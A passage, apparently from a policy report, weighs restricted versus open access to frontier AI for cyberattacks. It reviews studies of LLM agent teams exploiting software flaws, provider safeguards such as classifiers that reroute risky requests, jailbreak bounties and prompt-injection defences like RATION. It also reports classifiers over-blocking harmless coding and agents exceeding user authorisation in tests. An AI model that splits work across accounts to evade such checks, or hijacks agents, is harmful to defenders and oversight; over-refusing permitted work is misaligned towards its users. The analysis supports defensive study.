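Having only a few providers can also cause harm that none of them intends. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that agents running on the same model could all fail together, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

Political pressure works in a similar way. The American order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two models, but the company cut off all its customers to be sure of complying. According to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026), it was restoring Mythos to selected organisations two weeks later, with the government's permission. Defenders who relied on either model had lost it through a dispute they could not influence. No government could have cut them off in this way from a model already on their own machines.

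If a thief copies a restricted model, access immediately stops being exclusive, and defenders who never had access will have had no time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues think preventing theft by the most capable states is implausible, because it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. They would settle for security that stops terrorists and disloyal employees.

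Adding providers would leave fewer customers stranded when a service fails, but it would also create more places from which to steal a dangerous model. If each company had an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 10% with one company and 27% with three.

Control by a few providers also helps in an emergency, because they can repair or withdraw a faulty model. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already tuned thousands of open text models to remove theirs. Publishing weights is a poor precaution against theft, because it gives everyone the access that a thief might have failed to get. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be far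 worse than losing it to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use it for that purpose. Defenders worried about being cut off can keep an older open model in reserve, so nobody has to publish the newest one for them.

### Choosing who may compete

If two security companies compete for a customer and only one may use the best model for finding flaws and stopping attacks, the model's provider may have decided who wins. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described how this control over access had become a source of power. Security firms once competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI vetted researchers and organisations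 for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards.

A firm that gets early access can build better products and use its results to argue for access to the next model. A small firm without contacts at the provider may never catch up, however trustworthy it is. The general release is an imperfect substitute because its safeguards also catch some legitimate security work. The provider may also have interests of its own. Anthropic launched a product for finding vulnerabilities, Claude Security, in spring 2026, so some of the firms that ask it for access are potential competitors.

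Kapoor and colleagues also object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will refuse to do, and everyone who builds on it has to accept that decision. A hospital or a foreign government might reasonably want different limits, and open weights would let them set their own.

Selective access is meant to give defenders a head start with abilities that would be dangerous if anyone could use them. Someone has to choose who gets access unless everyone or nobody does, so this criticism is about how providers choose. They could publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an independent body hear appeals, all without admitting anyone dangerous. Axios also left open whether firms with access would build things that others could not match. Any advantage may be small if restricted models reach the public within a few months, but it could last if the same firms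 get access first each time.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other hostile groups, as governments do with nuclear material.

The argument for resilience starts from how hard it is for a model to recognise misuse. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, an attacker asks for help with a persuasive email. The model cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's orchestration software links it to a list of targets and a stolen password. Splitting the job among several agents makes misuse even harder to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be at the places under attack. Against fraudulent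 email, these are mail filters, secure browsers and staff training, and against biological weapons, they are controls on who can buy dangerous materials. These defences work whichever model the attacker used, if any.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three layers of control. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, developers would protect their weights, and providers would block malicious requests while giving verified researchers more freedom. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks let a provider ban users who try to get around the safeguards and make it hard for them to return. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread technology widely where defenders benefit most, and restrict it only where attackers have the advantage and the harm could be catastrophic.

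The two sides partly agree. Hendrycks and colleagues call nonproliferation a way to gain time to build resilience, not a permanent solution. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced systems might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they think open models trail the best models by only a few months, so governments trying to hold back a capability for longer would need increasingly harsh rules, including limits on what researchers may publish.

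Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for flaws tend to help defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage against power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws unfixed for years, sometimes because a system cannot stop running long enough for a repair or because the company that wrote its software no longer exists. Both could be right, since a browser that updates itself every few weeks is much easier to keep patched than a water plant. Counts of successful attacks by type of target, before and after a strong model became widely available, would help settle this.

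They also disagree about whether restrictions can work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, because both are physical, scarce and trackable. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the methods are public and rivals can catch up within months. Each view has some merit for multi-agent systems, because a published model cannot be recalled, but running 10,000 copies of it still requires the chips.

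Resilience is hard to put into practice because it needs legislatures, agencies, hospitals and thousands of small organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan, who support it, admit that the American government is not known for being good at this. A restriction may need only one order to one company. If governments fail to build the defences, wide access gives attackers the tools and leaves many of their targets as vulnerable as before. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction can also leave defences weak, because governments may feel safe enough to neglect them until someone finds a cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

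Part of the disagreement is about values, and counting attacks would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They especially object to restrictions that burden companies and harmless users because of what a few criminals might do. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which they regard as personal guesses that differ too widely to justify such limits. Hendrycks and colleagues put national security first, and think that freedom of information, though admirable in other areas, often has to give way to it. They want governments to tolerate a risk of losing control of AI altogether no higher than about three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

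Two people could therefore accept every number in the breach tables and still disagree about whether to require strong evidence before a government restricts a useful tool or before a developer publishes something that nobody can take back.

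## Experiments on what coordination among agents adds

If one agent can break into a website alone, restricting groups of agents won't prevent the break-in. The most relevant experiments would keep the model the same and change only the number of agents or how they work together, but few control for everything else. Early hacking tests found large gains from teams, but the teams also had other advantages. When researchers gave teams and lone agents equal computing budgets, the teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others, and the average gain was close to zero.

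### Teams of hackers

In early 2024, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* reported that a lone GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of 15 known software flaws when given a description of the flaw, but only 7% without one. A lone agent that had tried one kind of attack struggled to switch to another. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, responded by splitting the job among several agents. A planning agent explored the website and decided what to try, and a manager passed each idea to a specialist agent that could concentrate on it.

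They tested this team on copies of 14 real flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. It succeeded in 18% of attempts, 4.3 times the rate of a lone GPT-4 agent. With five attempts at each flaw, it exploited 42% of the flaws at least once, twice the lone agent's rate. Each run cost $4.39, or about $24 per success. A lone agent's run in the earlier study cost $3.52, so a bigger budget probably explains little of the gain.

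The sample was small, though. The team exploited about six flaws and the lone agent about three. The success rate per attempt fell by half when the researchers removed the reference documents they had picked for each specialist, and by the same amount when they replaced the specialists with one kind of general-purpose agent. When they called the specialists at random, without the planner, the rate fell to a thirteenth of the full team's, well below the lone agent's. Several agents therefore helped only when something directed them sensibly.

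*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten security professionals with several agent frameworks on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with the university's permission. The participants and agents searched the network for flaws, and the researchers scored each finding by its severity and technical difficulty. The researchers' own framework, ARTEMIS, has a supervising agent that starts subagents as needed and a separate module that checks their findings. A version of ARTEMIS that mixed models from several companies came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

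A second version of ARTEMIS ran only GPT-5, which makes it a better test of coordination because two single-agent frameworks also ran GPT-5. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, compared with 38.6 for OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 for CyAgent. But Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while the researchers scored ARTEMIS on ten hours of work. ARTEMIS also kept notes, summarised its progress and started again with a clear context. These features may have mattered more than its subagents, since it ran fewer than three at a time on average. The study had no lone agent that kept the same kind of notes and worked for the same ten hours. On Cybench, a set of shorter hacking exercises, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9%, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. They also had too few participants to test the network results for statistical significance.

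The subagents did have one visible benefit. When ARTEMIS found something promising, it started a subagent to investigate and went on searching. One of the professionals, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour and the mixed version $59, close to the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. Another multi-agent framework, Incalmo, found nothing on the same network because its rigid plan stalled early.

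### A hundred attempts at 2%

An operator with many agents can simply have all of them try the same thing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The agents don't need to communicate, and one agent could do the same by trying 100 times in a row. Banning orchestration would not prevent this if each customer could still run 100 separate agents. Limiting the number of agents would at least slow it down.

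For most real targets, 87% is far too high because the attempts are not independent. Copies of one model often miss the same flaws. They also face the same target, which may have no flaw that the model can find. And a defender who notices the first few failures can block the rest. The table shows how much this dependence matters. In every row, the average attempt succeeds 2% of the time.

| How the 2% arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
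|---|---|---|---|
| Every target falls to 2% of attempts | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| One target in five falls to 10% of attempts, the rest never | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| One target in twenty falls to 40% of attempts, the rest never | 2% | 5% | 5% |

The results from Zhu and colleagues look more like the lower rows. If their agent team's attempts had been independent, an 18% success rate per attempt would have given 63% over five attempts, rather than the observed 42%. Both figures fit a simple model in which the team could exploit about 45% of the flaws, with each attempt on those succeeding about 40% of the time, and could never exploit the rest. Two of the flaws it failed to exploit were in parts of a website that nothing visible pointed to.

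Coordination can also make later attempts better than earlier ones. In one case Zhu and colleagues describe, a specialist missed the intended flaw twice and reached it on the third run, and the planner used findings from earlier runs to give the next specialist a narrower assignment. A hundred agents that never communicate cannot gain this way. However, agents that share findings can also share a mistake, and then they will all search in the wrong place.

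Attackers are in a stronger position if they don't care which target they compromise. Attempts on different websites are closer to independent than repeated attempts on one website, so spreading 100 agents over 100 targets wastes less effort. This also requires no coordination beyond a list assigning agents to targets.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

In the largest controlled comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a lone agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers. In the second, an orchestrator directed the agents, and in the third, they debated as equals. The fourth was a hybrid, with both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents. The researchers tested 260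 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

| Tasks | Lone agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
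| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over every team and task, using a team instead of a lone agent changed performance by −0.3%. The financial questions suited teams because they were easy to divide. One agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings and a third its operations, while a lone agent had to search these one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A lone agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the object in three turns. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, though neither task needed its own agent. The team also used much of its budget on messages.

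Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work also made about 23% fewer factual errors than a lone agent, while teams that only combined separate answers made about 5% more.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. A strong lone agent leaves little room for improvement, but the coordination overhead remains. The table fits this rule only loosely, since lone agents were below that threshold on the command-line tasks, which include some security work, with a 34% success rate, and the orchestrated teams still did 19% worse. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weak because there were only six sets of tasks, and it loses significance when the analysis allows for results on the same tasks being related.

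The budgets were also tiny, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Four agents sharing that budget get around 1,200 each and spend some of those on messages. An operator who wants to get into one valuable network can pay for extra agents instead of dividing a fixed budget among them. Equal-budget tests are therefore better for judging whether teams are efficient than for judging what a rich operator could do with a team.

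In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that teams of agents generally did worse than a lone agent, even when the teams could use more tokens. Their study covered about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In each team, one agent spoke to the customer, another looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. A team could use up to four times the tokens of a fairly long lone-agent conversation. Teams did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed the basic technical checks and tied in the other. In the main analysis, they completed 28 percentage points fewer tasks on average. With no token limit, the best team result only matched the lone agent's, and it took 5.5 times the lone agent's typical number of tokens.

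The team was flawed, though. The planning agent did not have the tool definitions, which only the records agent had, and the records agent carried out just a quarter of the changes it was told to make exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix that raised this figure to 72% in a small trial, but they did not repeat the study with it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about well-designed teams, although it is good evidence that a plausible-looking team can be much worse than one agent.

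Experiments on reasoning problems give similar results, with less obvious faults in the design. In a Stanford study described by The Decoder, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five team designs, using four models and two sets of multi-step questions. With equal computing budgets, the single agent did at least as well as the teams, though Yang and Shi note an exception at the very smallest budgets. The proposed explanation is that information is lost every time one agent hands its work to another, while a single agent keeps everything in one train of thought.

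Even when each agent has information the others lack, more agents are not always better. In an experiment called the Flag Game, each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag and the group has to agree on the country. In tests with groups of 4 to 128 agents, accuracy rose up to about 16 agents and then fell, according to Thomson Reuters. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes one run in which 16 agents agreed on the right country and another in which 64 split between two answers because the extra agents supported a wrong answer as well as the right one.

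None of these experiments measured persuasion or work in biology, so the case for treating groups of agents as a special danger in those fields lacks this kind of evidence. The results in other fields suggest what to test, but only by analogy, and an experiment could easily overturn the comparisons that follow. A fraudster who sends an agent to each of 1,000 people needs many agents but little coordination, and the customer-service study gives some reason to doubt that three agents would handle one conversation better than one. Agents can divide a search of the scientific literature about as well as they can divide financial research. Planning a long series of laboratory steps, each of which depends on the last, may be more like Minecraft.

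### What a group costs

A rule of thumb attributed to the AI researcher Noam Brown is that four agents can finish a job in half the time one agent takes, at twice the cost. Half of the money would then go to messages, repeated work and dead ends that a lone agent would have avoided. This is worthwhile for someone in a hurry, but someone with a fixed budget and plenty of time could have a single agent do two jobs for the same money.

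The rule describes a task that divides fairly well. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a lone agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, an orchestrated team 28 and a hybrid team 44. For n agents, they estimated the number of turns as:

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten, so coordination work grows faster than the team. Most of the tests used fewer than ten agents, though, and the number of turns would grow more slowly in a system where most agents work without talking to each other.

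Splitting a task among agents can also save computing, because each agent holds less text in memory. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of five independent subtasks. A single agent that does them in order is still holding the text of the first four when it reaches the fifth, whereas five agents would each hold only the text of their own subtask.

The choice of model can matter far more than the number of agents. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, measured the cost of running different models through one of its simulated attacks. A test of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. The last two have open weights. For the price of one test with Opus, an operator could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. How much the extra runs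 help depends on how independent their outcomes are. If the cheaper model always gets stuck at the same step, all 71 runs will fail.

### When one agent is enough

Single agents are improving quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That rate is almost a sixfold increase in a year.

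Results on the institute's simulated networks show the same trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help.

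| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The time and cost figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

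The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary customer would face the safeguards, and a real security team would have had 15 hours to notice a typical intrusion. The test is strong evidence of what the models can do, but a poor guide to how often a customer's attack on a real company would succeed.

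The institute compared different models rather than single agents and teams, so its results can't settle how much a team would have added. They can be used to estimate the most that repeated attempts could add. At Mythos Preview's rate of 3 in 10 on the easier network, five independent attempts would raise the chance of success from 30% to 83%. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the harder network. Its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but even then a second independent attempt would raise the chance of success to 95%, and further attempts would add little.

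Upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra also cut both the median time and the median cost by more than 60%. By Brown's rule, adding three more agents saves less time and doubles the cost. An attacker who could get either would gain more from access to the best model than from permission to run a few extra copies of an older one.

More agents would still let an attacker reach more targets. At the median cost, running GPT-6.2 Astra against 100 networks like Zero Energy would total about $17,000, and 100 agents could work on all of them at once. Their number would make them dangerous even if they had no contact with each other. Software that detects large attacks by looking for messages between agents could miss this one.

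Coordination may become useful again on tasks that are too hard for today's best lone agents. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. It solved none of the "Elite" challenges. If the 45% rule applied here, teams would help on all but the easy challenges. But the rule comes from experiments with much weaker models and small teams, and 50 copies of an agent may fail at a task for the same reason that one does.

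Very large groups are even harder to judge from these experiments. Apart from the Flag Game, the comparisons that report a team size mostly used fewer than ten agents, far fewer than OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Measuring how much coordination contributed there would require spending the same millions of dollars again on agents that could not communicate.

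## Technical measures that limit what a user's agents can do

Providers have concentrated on limiting what ordinary customers can get from their strongest models. They can send risky requests to a weaker model, keep records that reveal misuse spread over many requests, or sell a model's finished work without letting customers use the model directly. Other measures determine how many agents may run, who is responsible for them and how much they may do before they are stopped.

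### Rerouting risky requests

The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards. A probe, a detector that monitors the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. If it does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, similar classifiers cover biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities and a few tasks in building large language models.

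The classifiers triggered throughout Anthropic's hacking tests, so Fable 5.1 performs about as well at hacking as Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers them gets no more help than an older model would have given.

It is harder to measure how many attackers they miss. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on many tasks. Nobody found one in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working attack from the model alone. An automated attacker run by another firm, Gray Swan, got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. Work divided among accounts or models can escape checks on single requests, and Trajectory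 Labs did get working attacks in four sessions that also used a weaker model.

These results show the safeguards are hard to beat, but they don't give the "share not blocked" used in the breach model. Zero successes in 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, even if the questions were typical of what attackers ask. Real attackers also have more than 74 hours. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources that it can catch people before they use them at scale.

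### False alarms

Classifiers trigger in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, according to Anthropic. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it is not a false-alarm rate. Anthropic counts a block as a mistake only if the request was outside what the classifier is meant to catch. If a vaccine researcher asks a dual-use question for legitimate work and gets the weaker model, that doesn't count as a mistake, because the classifier is meant to catch such questions.

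Even so, nearly all the users affected must be harmless. Suppose, as in the breach model, that 1 user in 100,000 is malicious and that everyone has the same number of sessions. If 5% of sessions triggered a classifier, at most about 1 in 5,000 of the flagged sessions would come from a malicious user.

Programmers complained soon after Fable 5 launched. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that the model would not look for unused code without first switching to Opus. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and ordinary programming words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could set off a block. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after its suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging even more often.

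Users can also trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers check files and search results that the model reads. The security blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, suspects this happened when Opus 5.5, which has similar safeguards, stopped partway through his work. He had not been trying to do anything offensive. He still thinks the restriction is right, and would have worried more if Anthropic had none.

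These measures can also cause problems for people other than the user. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus. The safeguard on building language models was at first invisible to users, which made its mistakes hard to notice or report. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this was "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the safeguard visible.

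Anthropic has since reduced the number of false alarms. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so it could release the model weeks or months earlier. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers signs that an account is trustworthy.

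Classifiers that rarely trigger in a single session can still disrupt a group of agents. If each of 20 agents had an independent 5% chance of triggering a classifier, at least one would do so in 64% of jobs. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then switches to a weaker model and stays there until the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up a fallback themselves, or the blocked agent gets no answer. A team of agents running overnight could lose one because a classifier flagged a harmless file.

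### Records across requests

Anthropic keeps all requests and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days to catch attackers who get past the classifiers. The records let it connect events across sessions and accounts. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026. It changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, but it affected organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps nothing after answering. Anthropic promised to log every time a person looks at the records and not to train models on them.

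Anthropic's data-log requirement reduces privacy. Many banks, hospitals and law firms have rules about who may see their data, and some independent testers withheld their private test questions from Fable 5 because of the requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors did not adopt it too.

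In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previewed a system that looks for misuse across several interactions while the customer keeps control of the data. Customers can store the data on their own computers, or leave it with OpenAI and hold the encryption keys. Axios reports that OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the requests or answers behind it.

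Anthropic announced a similar plan in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the plan, large customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated monitoring checks them. The alarms go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic needs to review them. This is useful against a thief who has stolen an employee's password, but if the organisation itself were the attacker, it would be reviewing alarms about its own conduct. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, so Anthropic has given up some of its ability to connect their requests. Anthropic reports many attempts at misuse in recent months but does not say how many the 30-day records helped it catch.

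### A patch instead of a model

A provider can also give customers a model's results without direct access to the model. In August 2026, Anthropic began running Claude Security, its tool for finding flaws in code, on Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a customer selects a codebase and receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

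This gives defenders the benefit of a restricted model without the usual problem of having their questions wrongly flagged, because they don't send the model any questions. But a product does only the jobs its designer anticipated, and a security team investigating an unusual break-in may need to ask the model something else.

The results can also help attackers, because a list of flaws in widely used free software is useful to them until everyone has installed the fixes. The protection therefore depends partly on customers scanning only code they own. Anthropic claims that the risk is much lower than with direct use. This is plausible because the customer has far fewer ways to steer the model, but the claim is based on this reasoning, not on a published test.

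### Caps on agents and spending

A cap on simultaneous agents slows attackers. If each attack took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, an operator limited to 10 agents would need more than six days to attack 100 such networks, compared with less than one day without the cap. Defenders would have more time to notice the attacks and warn each other. A software company checking 100 of its own products would face the same delay.

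A spending cap limits how much a user's agents can do in total. The autumn campaign against 1,200 websites cost about $5,000, so a $500 cap would have ended it after about 120 sites. At an 8% success rate, that means roughly 10 breaches instead of 96. But a fixed cap allows more runs as models get cheaper. With GPT-6 Astra, $1,000 paid for two median runs against the test network; with GPT-6.2 Astra, it pays for five. These are only calculations, and in practice attackers might respond to a cap by choosing their targets more carefully.

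Providers can also make it costly to probe their safeguards. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has answered, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its classifiers. It charges for these blocks in biology, copying and language-model development, where its false-alarm rates are lowest, but not in cybersecurity. Honest users still pay for some requests that the classifiers block by mistake.

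A cap on each account does little unless the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person. Websites have a similar problem with visiting agents, and identifiers are one proposed solution.

### Tying agents to people

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information that others could look up. If an agent malfunctioned, people would know whom to contact to shut it down, and investigators would know where to start after an incident. They thought identifiers would be most useful for agents that can have large effects, such as by making payments or contacting people.

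Identifiers let other parties set limits on agents, though an identifier alone doesn't stop an agent from doing anything. On Moltbook, each person running agents had about 88 of them on average. With reliable identifiers, a website could give one person's 88 agents a single vote between them, or one person's share of its free service.

Many agents currently have no identity of their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) explains that an agent either borrows its user's authority or acts under a separate identity, and that industry guidance recommends a separate identity. If an agent borrows its user's authority, a website may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent took an action.

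Agent identifiers work only if enough websites refuse agents that lack them, since an attacker has no reason to volunteer one. Refusing these agents also shuts out people with good reasons to be anonymous, such as a journalist whose agent is researching a powerful company. And a stolen identifier would point investigators to the wrong person.

### RATION

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, but a series of permitted actions can still do damage. An agent with permission to restart a company's server could keep restarting it until nobody can use it. RATION (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) is a system that counts an agent's actions. It is meant mainly to protect honest users from hijacked agents, which follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file.

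Before a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and turns it into explicit rules. They can fix a value (send email only to this address), limit one action (at most $200 per transfer) or limit a total (at most three emails). RATION then adds rules based on records of similar tasks. These list the tools the agent may use and set a threshold for each of three quantities:

- the number of times the agent uses any tool
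- the number of times it changes data or contacts an outside party
- the number of tokens it uses

By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of the harmless past tasks stayed within. RATION doesn't combine the three counts into a single risk score.

During the task, a simple program without a language model checks every action before it happens. If an action breaks an explicit rule or uses a tool that is not on the list of allowed tools, the program blocks it and gives the agent the reason. If an action would exceed a threshold, the program holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. That threshold then rises to 1.5 times its previous value, and the agent may propose the action again.

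The thresholds therefore slow agents down rather than stop them. If the limit on changes and outside contacts started at 20, an agent that always insisted would be interrupted five times in its first 150 such actions. The thresholds also interrupt harmless tasks. Each is low enough that 5% of the past tasks would have exceeded it, so between 5% and 15% would have exceeded at least one of the three.

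Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks. The table compares agents without a defence to agents with RATION.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
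| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Stricter defences stopped more attacks on DTap, the hardest set, but made the agents much less useful. With one that limited the available tools, 11.2% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed only 29% of their tasks when not under attack. RATION's overhead was moderate. On DTap's telecom tasks, agents used about a third more tokens with it.

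Most of the protection came from the rules in the user's request. On AgentDyn, limits on single actions reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%, and limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. Adding the list of permitted tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the three thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. However, the thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%, and on the telecom tasks the thresholds stopped no additional attacks. The results are good evidence for tracking an agent's actions against limits the user has stated, but weaker evidence for thresholds based on past behaviour.

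The team also let automated attackers study RATION and gave them up to 200 attempts at each telecom task. Their success rate reached 15.7%, compared with 6.4% for the standard attacks. All the successes came through a part of the agent's setup that RATION assumes is trustworthy. After the team protected that part, the rate fell to 1.2%.

RATION may also help when nobody is attacking. In 12 tasks where a web page was missing, agents without RATION exceeded the user's authorisation 10 times, for example by searching parts of a website that the user had not mentioned. Agents with RATION never did this. The sample is small, but this test did use a multi-agent framework, Microsoft's Magentic-One.

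None of this restrains a malicious user, because RATION treats any user request as legitimate, even one to attack 1,200 websites. Such a request would probably match none of the usual kinds of task, in which case RATION allows every tool and applies its highest thresholds. A provider could perhaps adapt the idea by setting the limits itself and counting across all of a customer's tasks, but the tests did not measure how well that would work.

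### A budget for permissions

Parkinson and colleagues published their proposal, elastic least privilege, in the same month. RATION counts what an agent does, whereas this system charges for the permissions an agent holds, whether or not it uses them. The agent starts with a few free permissions and borrows others for a limited time. Each minute costs:

closeness factor × sum of (power × repetition factor) over all borrowed permissions

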